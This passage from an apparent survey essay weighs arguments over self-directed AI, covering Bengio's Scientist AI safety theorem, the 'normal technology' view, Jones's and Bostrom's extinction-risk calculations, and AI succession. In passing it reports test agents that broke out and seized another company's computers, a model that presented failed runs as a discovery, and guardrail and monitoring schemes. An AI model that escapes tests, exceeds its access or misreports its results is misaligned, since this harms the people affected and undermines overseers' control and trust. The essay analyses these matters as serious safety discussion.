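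Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to have no goals because its training would not reward it for changing the world. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody would score it on what happened after it gave an answer. If it were instead rewarded for being right next year, it could learn to make next year more predictable. Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. Announcing that a candidate will win may help her win, and if two different forecasts would each come true once published, the system is in effect choosing the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry out a plan over time.

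### What the safety proof leaves open

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that training would rarely produce a dangerous system by accident. They assume that a second check, called a guardrail, withholds any answer that the system itself predicts would do too much harm. A dangerous predictor is one that would still raise the risk of a specified disaster above a set limit, because it underestimates the harm in its own answers. Their theorem is:

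Chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by how badly they score on the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

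Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But real mistakes are rarely independent. A predictor with a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might approve all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only an illustration and their theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors matched the ways predictors with similar scores commonly differ.

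They think C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, and nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any could not show that R is small.

The theorem does not cover several other problems. Bengio and colleagues have listed requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but have not produced a finished method for it. Even a perfect predictor might lack the data to recognise a new hazard, and several answers that are each safe enough could together cause a disaster. The system might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which people could not inspect.

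### Where the project stands

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported in January that he had become convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, while most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents. Changing course would be expensive for them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that designs that aim for guaranteed safety usually differ greatly from the standard method of training the best models. LawZero published the theorem in July 2026 and described the system, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as having no stake in the outcomes of its predictions.

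The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Bengio that things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. In November he told CBS News that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals, to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost always lead to cheating (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). The 2025 proposal had already included a quicker option, a guardrail adapted from an existing language model. It would give weaker protection, because a model that learned by imitating people may have picked up human goals.

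### What people might owe a self-directed mind

Another reason for caution is that a self-directed mind might be able to suffer. If it could, its makers might owe it protection, and they could copy it millions of times before anyone noticed its suffering. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He said new knowledge might justify ending the ban early or extending it.

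One reply is that computers will never be conscious, a view that Adewumi and colleagues cite in discussing machine ethics. Searle's argument supports this view, at least for machines that only run a program. If it is right, the ban would hold back research and protect nobody. But Metzinger's case depends only on a serious chance that the sceptics are wrong, and there is no accepted test for consciousness that could rule this out.

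This moral reason is only loosely connected to the case for tools, because a machine could be self-directed without being conscious, or the reverse. The moral reason and the case for tools also conflict once a conscious agent exists, since switching it off might protect people but wrong the machine. Bengio and colleagues worry that people's readiness to see consciousness in machines, along with ordinary sympathy, could lead some to give AI a goal of preserving itself.

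### Whether useful work needs autonomy

Bengio argues that we can have the benefits of AI without building agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. He has a good case in science. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins without acting as an agent, and a Scientist AI could suggest the experiment that would best distinguish between rival theories and leave people to carry it out.

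The case for tools is much weaker for work that consists of thousands of small actions. If a job like Sumner's took 10,000 steps and an engineer spent 30 seconds approving each, the approvals would take 83 hours, more than two working weeks. She would probably stop reading the steps long before the end, and competition would push her employer to drop the approvals. Such work needs a system that sets its own intermediate goals, but not one that chooses its final goal or works without limits.

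Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the harm each action might do and block the risky ones, far faster than a person could. They say the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked. The method would therefore have to match the most capable agents, though nobody has yet shown that it works at full scale. Their argument is more for building tools first than for building only tools, because they accept that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one.

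### Whether anyone can separate tools from agents

Bengio and colleagues agree with their critics that agency comes in degrees. They describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program queries it for what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats the process. The whole system then pursues that goal, even though Scientist AI itself still only estimates probabilities.

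A rule can work even when the boundary it enforces is blurred. No natural boundary separates safe driving speeds from dangerous ones, yet speed limits save lives, and certificates like those in the Knight essay could set limits for agents in the same way. The bigger problem is that the boundary is easy to cross. Anyone with a copy of a powerful predictor could write the short program in private, and a certificate would not stop them. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures cannot prevent this on their own, and call for laws, international treaties and security around the system. A world that built only tools would still have to control who could use the most powerful ones, and for what purposes.

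## The argument that the danger is overstated

A ban on self-directed AI would be unnecessary if people were going to stay in control anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should stay in control. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, that people and institutions will decide how, and that keeping control requires no technical breakthrough. They still consider AI important, and count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They later conceded, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

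### Capability, power and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" muddles capability (what a system can do) with power (its ability to change the world around it). They expect AI's capability to grow indefinitely, but they think people can limit how much power it gets. A system that could run a bank has little power if it is only allowed to send suggestions to a clerk. Writers such as Bostrom doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system in that position, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

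Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with methods borrowed from engineering and computer security, rather than have a person approve every action. An agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, could be allowed to read invoices but not to change account numbers. It could stop automatically after paying out a set sum, and each payment could stay reversible for a day. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in such ways.

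Those who think the danger is overstated also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because letting a car learn by crashing is too dangerous. Generative AI did spread quickly, reaching about 40% of American adults within two years of its mass release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer cost far more, and the 40% includes people who ask a chatbot for one recipe a month.

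Slow adoption protects workers better than it protects the victims of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. The same is true of an AI agent that breaks out of a test. In 2025 they had argued that a dangerous system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips from a shop because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would shut it down. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. They gained control of another company's computers by finding weaknesses, without anyone deciding to give it to them.

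### Resilience as the main defence

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm would happen. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the customer is running a sale or a fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences work whether the attacker is a person or a misaligned AI.

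Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on restrictions on who may have powerful models, because such restrictions would gain only a little time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model anyone can download scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people years ago, and that defenders gained from having them too.

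Some people who think the danger is overstated admit that the transition may be rough. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also admit that the United States government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. This weakens their case, since a defence that governments have neglected for years may not be ready when people need it. A six-month delay could help a lot if defenders used the time.

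Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers took the 2% seriously while they measured. They also had telescopes that could settle the question years in advance, and AI researchers have no comparable instrument.

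### The 2026 restatement

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on rapid progress than the 2025 essay did. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to give early warning. The 2025 essay discussed this possibility briefly and described a gradual increase in automation as more likely.

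Despite these concessions, they maintain their main claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who stop there, and they want to know how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Their plan includes alignment as one of several defences, of which they call resilience the most neglected.

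The restatement is therefore less reassuring than the 2025 essay. If institutions need dramatic reform to cope, as Kapoor and colleagues now say, then people who doubt the reform will happen have reason to worry even if they accept the rest of the argument.

### LeCun's argument from design

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun argued that a very capable machine would not want control, because intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He said evolution gave that wish to social animals such as baboons and chimpanzees, but not to orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary. Engineers would have to build it into a machine, and they have no reason to. LeCun would design systems that plan their actions to meet objectives written by people, including guardrails the systems cannot override.

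LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. Engineers might first build a system as intelligent as a cat and correct its faults before going further, much as they made jet engines reliable through decades of refinement. If one system went wrong anyway, people could use well-behaved systems to police it. He has also thought there is plenty of time. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) compares seven forecasts of AGI, and his, 2040 to 2050 or later, is the latest.

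LeCun's point about evolution rules out one bad argument, that machines will want to rule because people do. It does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which is that a machine has reasons to gain control even without an evolved drive. Developers also do not build today's leading agents to LeCun's design, since they train them by reward instead of writing down objectives. His guardrails might solve this problem if someone built them, but engineers would still have to specify what people want, which was Wiener's difficulty. Policing AI with AI also depends on the policing systems not having the same fault, and companies that train their systems in similar ways may produce similar faults.

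### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) holds that Good's intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than anyone has given. One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If half the time in a research project is spent thinking and half running experiments, a machine that thinks instantly only doubles the speed. Chips and energy are also finite, and large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance.

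A simple calculation shows how much harder ideas would have to get. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the speed of the work, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first three doublings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and 6.75 months | Progress keeps speeding up, and on paper becomes infinite within four years |
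| Twice as much | 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress stays steady |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15 and 18.75 months | Progress slows down |

Thorstad's argument works only if research gets more than twice as hard with each doubling. His chip figure falls well short of that. Density doubled about every two years, so the 18-fold rise in researchers was spread over some 20 doublings, which means only about 15% more researchers each time. However, doubling chip density does not double an AI's ability to do research, and the calculation ignores the time that experiments take. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and the weak return on computing power are therefore better objections than his point about ideas. Even these do not rule out a short burst of rapid progress, and Carlsmith's version of the case for danger does not depend on an explosion.

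Tests of AI as a researcher mostly support the sceptics for now. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own but discarded them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped after spending less than half the credit.

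Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. But a different test in October gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

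Company data show that agents are improving quickly but still have far to go. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relies on those benchmarks. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Naam has good evidence that such forecasts run too fast, but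 the success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months, which gives no reason to expect a long wait.

### Test scores and real work

Epoch AI's trial on its own tasks is among the best evidence that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Its staff chose jobs they do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results against the requirements they set for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the job over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best of the six models tested in an October round averaged 65% across 11 tasks.

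*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models passed any task in the November round. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in that round, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

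A score of 65% can still mean a useless result. In an October example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. An employer who must find and fix such mistakes saves less time than the score suggests.

The trial gives less support to the idea that change will stay gradual. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to about 82% in less than a month. Hong and colleagues also expect each job to pass to AI as it crosses the 100% line, so slow gains in quality could produce sudden changes in who does the work. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because AI now usually gets it right the first time. AI does best at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a computer, so weakness at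 writing research articles is little evidence of how well an agent could attack a network.

### When AI might beat professionals at everything

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives distant dates for a demanding milestone. The institute defined AGI as AI on sale to the public that, within a cost limit, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May, it polled its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction). Assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

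The panel's dates depend heavily on the word "every". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) uses a lower standard, AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its dates are a reasonable guide to when AI might take over all office work, but a system could escape control before it outperformed the best accountants and librarians.

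### Sceptical claims that events have tested

Some older claims no longer hold. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program". That may describe how a language model produces text, but the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem disproved the inference that it could never solve hard problems. In 2025, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane classed generative AI as "narrow" AI, suited to precise tasks. The same models now write large programs and do research-level physics. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest was defensible in April 2025, but Sumner's 11-day translation of a whole codebase has made it out of date.

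Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits everyone and people are already near the limit. This has held up so far, though only narrowly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people now thinks it is close. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professionals beat the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. A tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, but it would also occur if AI were about to pull ahead, so the next few rounds matter. Their other prediction, that AI will not be much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, is harder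 to check. Getting people to give to charity would not refute it, for example, since many give willingly.

The claim that agents lack research judgement still stands. Lee's *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* offers a possible explanation: a model's internal connections stop changing after training. An agent therefore can't develop hunches over months of experiments, as a scientist does, and has to work from whatever notes fit in its working memory. This would explain why the agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues did not learn from their dead ends. However, this limitation applies to current designs, which developers are trying to change.

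### Company interests and present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction serves the companies that sell AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has been a marketing tool since the 1950s, when John McCarthy needed one name to sell a mixture of projects to a funder and set them apart from Wiener's cybernetics. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warned that revenue or national security motivated some of the competing claims about the technology. The suspicion has grown as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), some sceptics say frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in.

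Financial motives are a good reason to discount a company's own statements, but they don't show that the danger is unreal. Butler, Turing and Wiener warned of the danger without having a financial stake in AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Warnings can also cost a company money, since fears about hacking led the US government to delay some of the two companies' recent releases.

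Critics also say that extinction talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination against minorities. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money.

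The two concerns conflict over who should have powerful AI. Keeping it in a few closely guarded laboratories might make an escape less likely, but Narayanan and Kapoor fear this would worsen inequality and make abuse of power easier. Spreading it widely would help more people defend themselves but make a dangerous system harder to recall. Outside audits and compulsory accident reports avoid this conflict, because they would help against both biased software and agents that escape their tests.

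## The argument that building such minds is worth the danger

Someone can believe that self-directed AI might kill everyone and still want people to build it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligent machine might be able to prevent most of those deaths. On this view, people have to weigh the danger of building such a machine against the harm of going without it. A few people even think that machines taking over from humanity could be a good outcome in itself.

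### Medicine, growth and an end to scarcity

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds AI while warning about its dangers. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could go right with fully self-directed AI. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei expects the largest gains in biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a great many talented AIs doing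 research could make such discoveries ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Amodei guesses that strong AI would bring prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also hopes for an end to extreme poverty. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year, and growth of 20% a year would raise it to about $12,000 in a decade, close to China's level. He calls this a "dream scenario" that would take deliberate effort.

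Recent results support part of his case. His definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and OpenAI's agents did this in September 2026 when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This shows that AI can speed up a science limited mainly by thinking. It is much weaker evidence of how soon AI could cure Alzheimer's disease, because medical researchers also have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

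Amodei's best evidence from biology is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and won its creators a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold is a tool, so it also supports Bengio's case for doing without agents. Amodei argues that the big gains will come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments. He may be right that such AI would make progress faster, but the only benefits that can justify the danger are those that safer machines could not deliver, or could deliver only much later.

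The gains may also go to only a few people. Amodei is less confident that they will be shared than he is about the science. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. A cheap vaccine can spread widely even in a very unequal world, as smallpox vaccination did, but income is harder to share because it would go to whoever owned the machines.

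### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how much risk of extinction such gains could justify. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everybody. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living it has reached. The best time to stop is when

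v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the number of years of consumption that a year of life is worth to someone who consumes c. In American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

If the yearly chance of extinction is 1% and survival is worth six years' consumption, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. That year also brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, however, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once survival is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop.

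How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic preferences), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction approaches a fixed upper limit.

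| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's model, people with logarithmic preferences should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while slightly more cautious people should stop running the AI within five years. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and nobody in the table should run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both percentages to illustrate the trade-off, so his model is a poor guide to what to do, but it clearly shows which assumptions matter.

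His second model treats extinction as a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Society should adopt the AI if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

where δ is now the one-off chance that everyone dies. The table gives the highest chance worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
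|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little to cautious people. On Jones's scale, an average American with a γ of 2 has a satisfaction of 6 today and can never get above 7. Moving immediately from 6 to 7 would justify at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

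Longer lives change the answer because extinction also has to be measured in years of life lost. Someone who has little use for more money may still want another hundred years. A 10% chance of extinction would be too high for anyone with a γ of 2 or 3 if AI brought only wealth, but acceptable if AI also doubled lifespans. The case for cautious people to accept a large risk of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI would improve medicine enough to extend their lives.

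Jones's model also assumes that everyone has the same rising consumption, and the answer changes if the gains go to a few. He notes that poor people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a v of 2.5 and should accept the 2% yearly risk that an average American should refuse. But this result assumes that their own consumption grows by 10% a year. If the owners of the AI took most of the gain and this person's consumption grew by 2%, g/δ would be 1, and they should refuse too.

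### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to make loss of control a serious subject, but his recent work gives reasons to accept a high risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who decline to play roulette are safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying of the disease a little later.

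He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people care 3% less about each later year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44%.

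The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, since safety research could lower the risk while people wait. But people also die while they wait. Balancing the two, Bostrom's basic model recommends launching when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, m₁ is the much lower rate after a successful launch, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. This formula gives the values in the last column below.

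| Yearly reduction in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom's main result is that the best delay is usually a few years at most. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. In the table, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the model's best launch date still carries a 19% chance that everyone will die.

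A more detailed version of the argument considers when safety work is most useful. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks and months. He therefore advises moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on people being able to contain the finished system safely during the pause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out during a test, so the pause may be less safe than it is in Bostrom's model.

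Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computing power might pile up during the pause and cause a more sudden jump when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

However, people can support delay without rejecting superintelligence outright. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Jones also says it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, some pause is better than none under some assumptions.

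Better medicine would further reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. They might then sensibly wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at present death rates. If AI tools can slow ageing, they weaken the best reason for hurrying to build more dangerous AI. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, so the case for waiting depends heavily on whether the tools or the agents come first.

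### Consent and future generations

A company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone, including people who would have refused, whereas a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects on his own behalf in *Full speed ahead*, pointing out that he is 58 and that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he reaches 65. He admires both Amodei and Bostrom in some ways, but finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

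An average gain does not answer this objection, because people have different interests. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life but carries a 30% chance of killing everybody. Launching it would raise a 90-year-old's expected remaining life from three years to about 16, but lower a 20-year-old's from 60 years to 56. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. But counting their interests for more does not give anyone permission to risk other people's lives.

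Supporters of building such minds can reply that delay also harms people without their consent, since a woman dying of cancer never agreed to wait for safer AI. They can add that governments already allow hazards, such as roads and power stations, without asking each citizen. But those hazards are much smaller, and voters can change the rules after an accident. If people can consent to a risk of extinction at all, they would have to do so through some public decision. Neither a company's calculation that most people would benefit nor the claim that someone else will build such minds anyway counts as consent.

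Future generations cannot take part in this decision, and Bostrom's model deliberately leaves them out. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that the best timing overall also depends on factors outside the paper. Including future people can reverse the result. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-thousandth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, a thousand times as much. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

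Jones found that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. Some of that rise comes from assuming that births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population keeps growing faster. Jones gives a simpler example without that assumption, in which doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

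Both figures come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could gain the same long lives a century later at much less risk, adopting AI now would add only one century of longer lives, a tiny part of the long future that makes the figures so high. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are equally bad for someone who cares only about their own survival, but if 10% of people died, the other 90% could still have children and rebuild.

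### Machines as successors

Some people would not see the end of human rule as a loss. Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts Joy drew on, wrote in *Mind Children* of a future in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he welcomed it. In a 1995 interview with Wired, preserved by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. In *Robot* (1998), according to a summary of the book, he expected these "children of our minds" to share human goals and values.

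In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes how the handover might work once taxes on robot companies supported everyone on Earth. Only humans could vote, and the companies' software would have laws built into it. Anyone could become a machine, but they would have to leave Earth and give up the legal rights of a human being. In space, former humans and companies cut off from Earth would redesign themselves as they liked.

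Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training by reward that developers now use on AI agents, thinks succession by AI or by technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can make all of humanity follow one plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
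4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

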